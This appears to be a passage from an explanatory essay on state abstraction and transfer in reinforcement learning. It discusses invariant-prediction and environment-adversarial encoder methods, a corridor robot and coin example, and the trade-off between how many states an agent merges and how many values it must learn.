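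The method finds the reward's ancestors by searching for variables that predict the reward equally well in all training environments, then repeating the search for the variables that predict those. A variable that is only correlated with the reward in one environment fails this test when another environment breaks the correlation, so a single environment may not be enough. The theory also assumes that each environment results from an intervention on a single variable. The exact search handles only linear relationships, and its computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

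In a linear test with three training environments, the method dropped the one irrelevant variable and made no errors in new environments, while a model that used all three variables could make arbitrarily large errors. For images, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues instead train an encoder and penalise it if a second network can predict from its output which environment an image came from. After training with two background colours, this method predicted a simulated runner's movements on new backgrounds better than the alternatives. With new camera angles, its errors also grew, but more slowly than those of the baselines.

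In the corridor, the method succeeds if the coin's position varies within each environment. The position then helps predict the reward in every environment, so it counts as an ancestor, and the robot's cell alone predicts the reward poorly. If the coin is in cell 5 in every environment, the robot's cell is enough to predict the reward, and nothing in the method requires keeping the coin's position.

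The method's penalty can even push the agent to discard information about the coin's location. Suppose the coin is always in cell 5 in one environment and always in cell 1 in the other. Its location then reveals the environment, which the encoder is trained to hide, but also determines the reward, which the encoder is trained to help predict. Whether the encoder keeps the location depends on how strongly the designers weight these two objectives. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues exclude this situation by assuming that whatever varies between environments doesn't affect the reward. Designers must therefore already know that the coin matters to the reward before they use the method.

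### What finer classes cost

Merging no states would avoid all of these difficulties, but the number of values to learn grows quickly with the number of details in the state. Suppose the corridor robot's state also includes ten details with two possibilities each, such as the coin's place and whether the light is on. If the robot keeps track of only its own cell, it has 3 classes and 6 values to learn. With all ten details, it has $3\times 2^{10}=3{,}072$ classes and 6,144 values. If it must try each action 50 times in each class, it needs 307,200 tries instead of 300.

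The robot with the finer abstraction also learns less that it can reuse. If each detail had a single value throughout training and varies freely afterwards, the robot has seen only 1 class in 1,024. It then has to guess even when only the light has changed. Mustakim and Lehnert found the same problem in agents given long histories, and a small abstraction avoided it.

Vereecken and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between transfer cover and transfer value. Transfer cover is the set of states in a new task whose classes the agent already knows from an earlier one, and transfer value is how good a policy the classes permit. They argue that, except in trivial cases, no abstraction maximises both. Merging more states across tasks can always increase the cover, but past a certain point each further merge rules out the best policy.

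In 660 small grid tasks with six cells each and 2,544 states in total, merging by outcome equivalence left 370 classes. Most of the reduction came from tasks that were identical except for where the agent started, so merging across different layouts saved less than the totals suggest. Computing the classes required checking 5,460 sequences of up to six actions for each state. Limiting the sequences to three actions reduced this to 84 checks per state and gave 217 classes, but lost the guarantee that the best policy would carry over.

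Keeping the coin's place in the corridor adds little by comparison, because it only doubles the number of classes from three to six. The harder part is knowing which of the ten details to keep. If the designers know that the coin matters, the robot needs 12 values instead of 6. If they know only that one of the ten details matters, a merge that is safe for all the possibilities must keep all ten.
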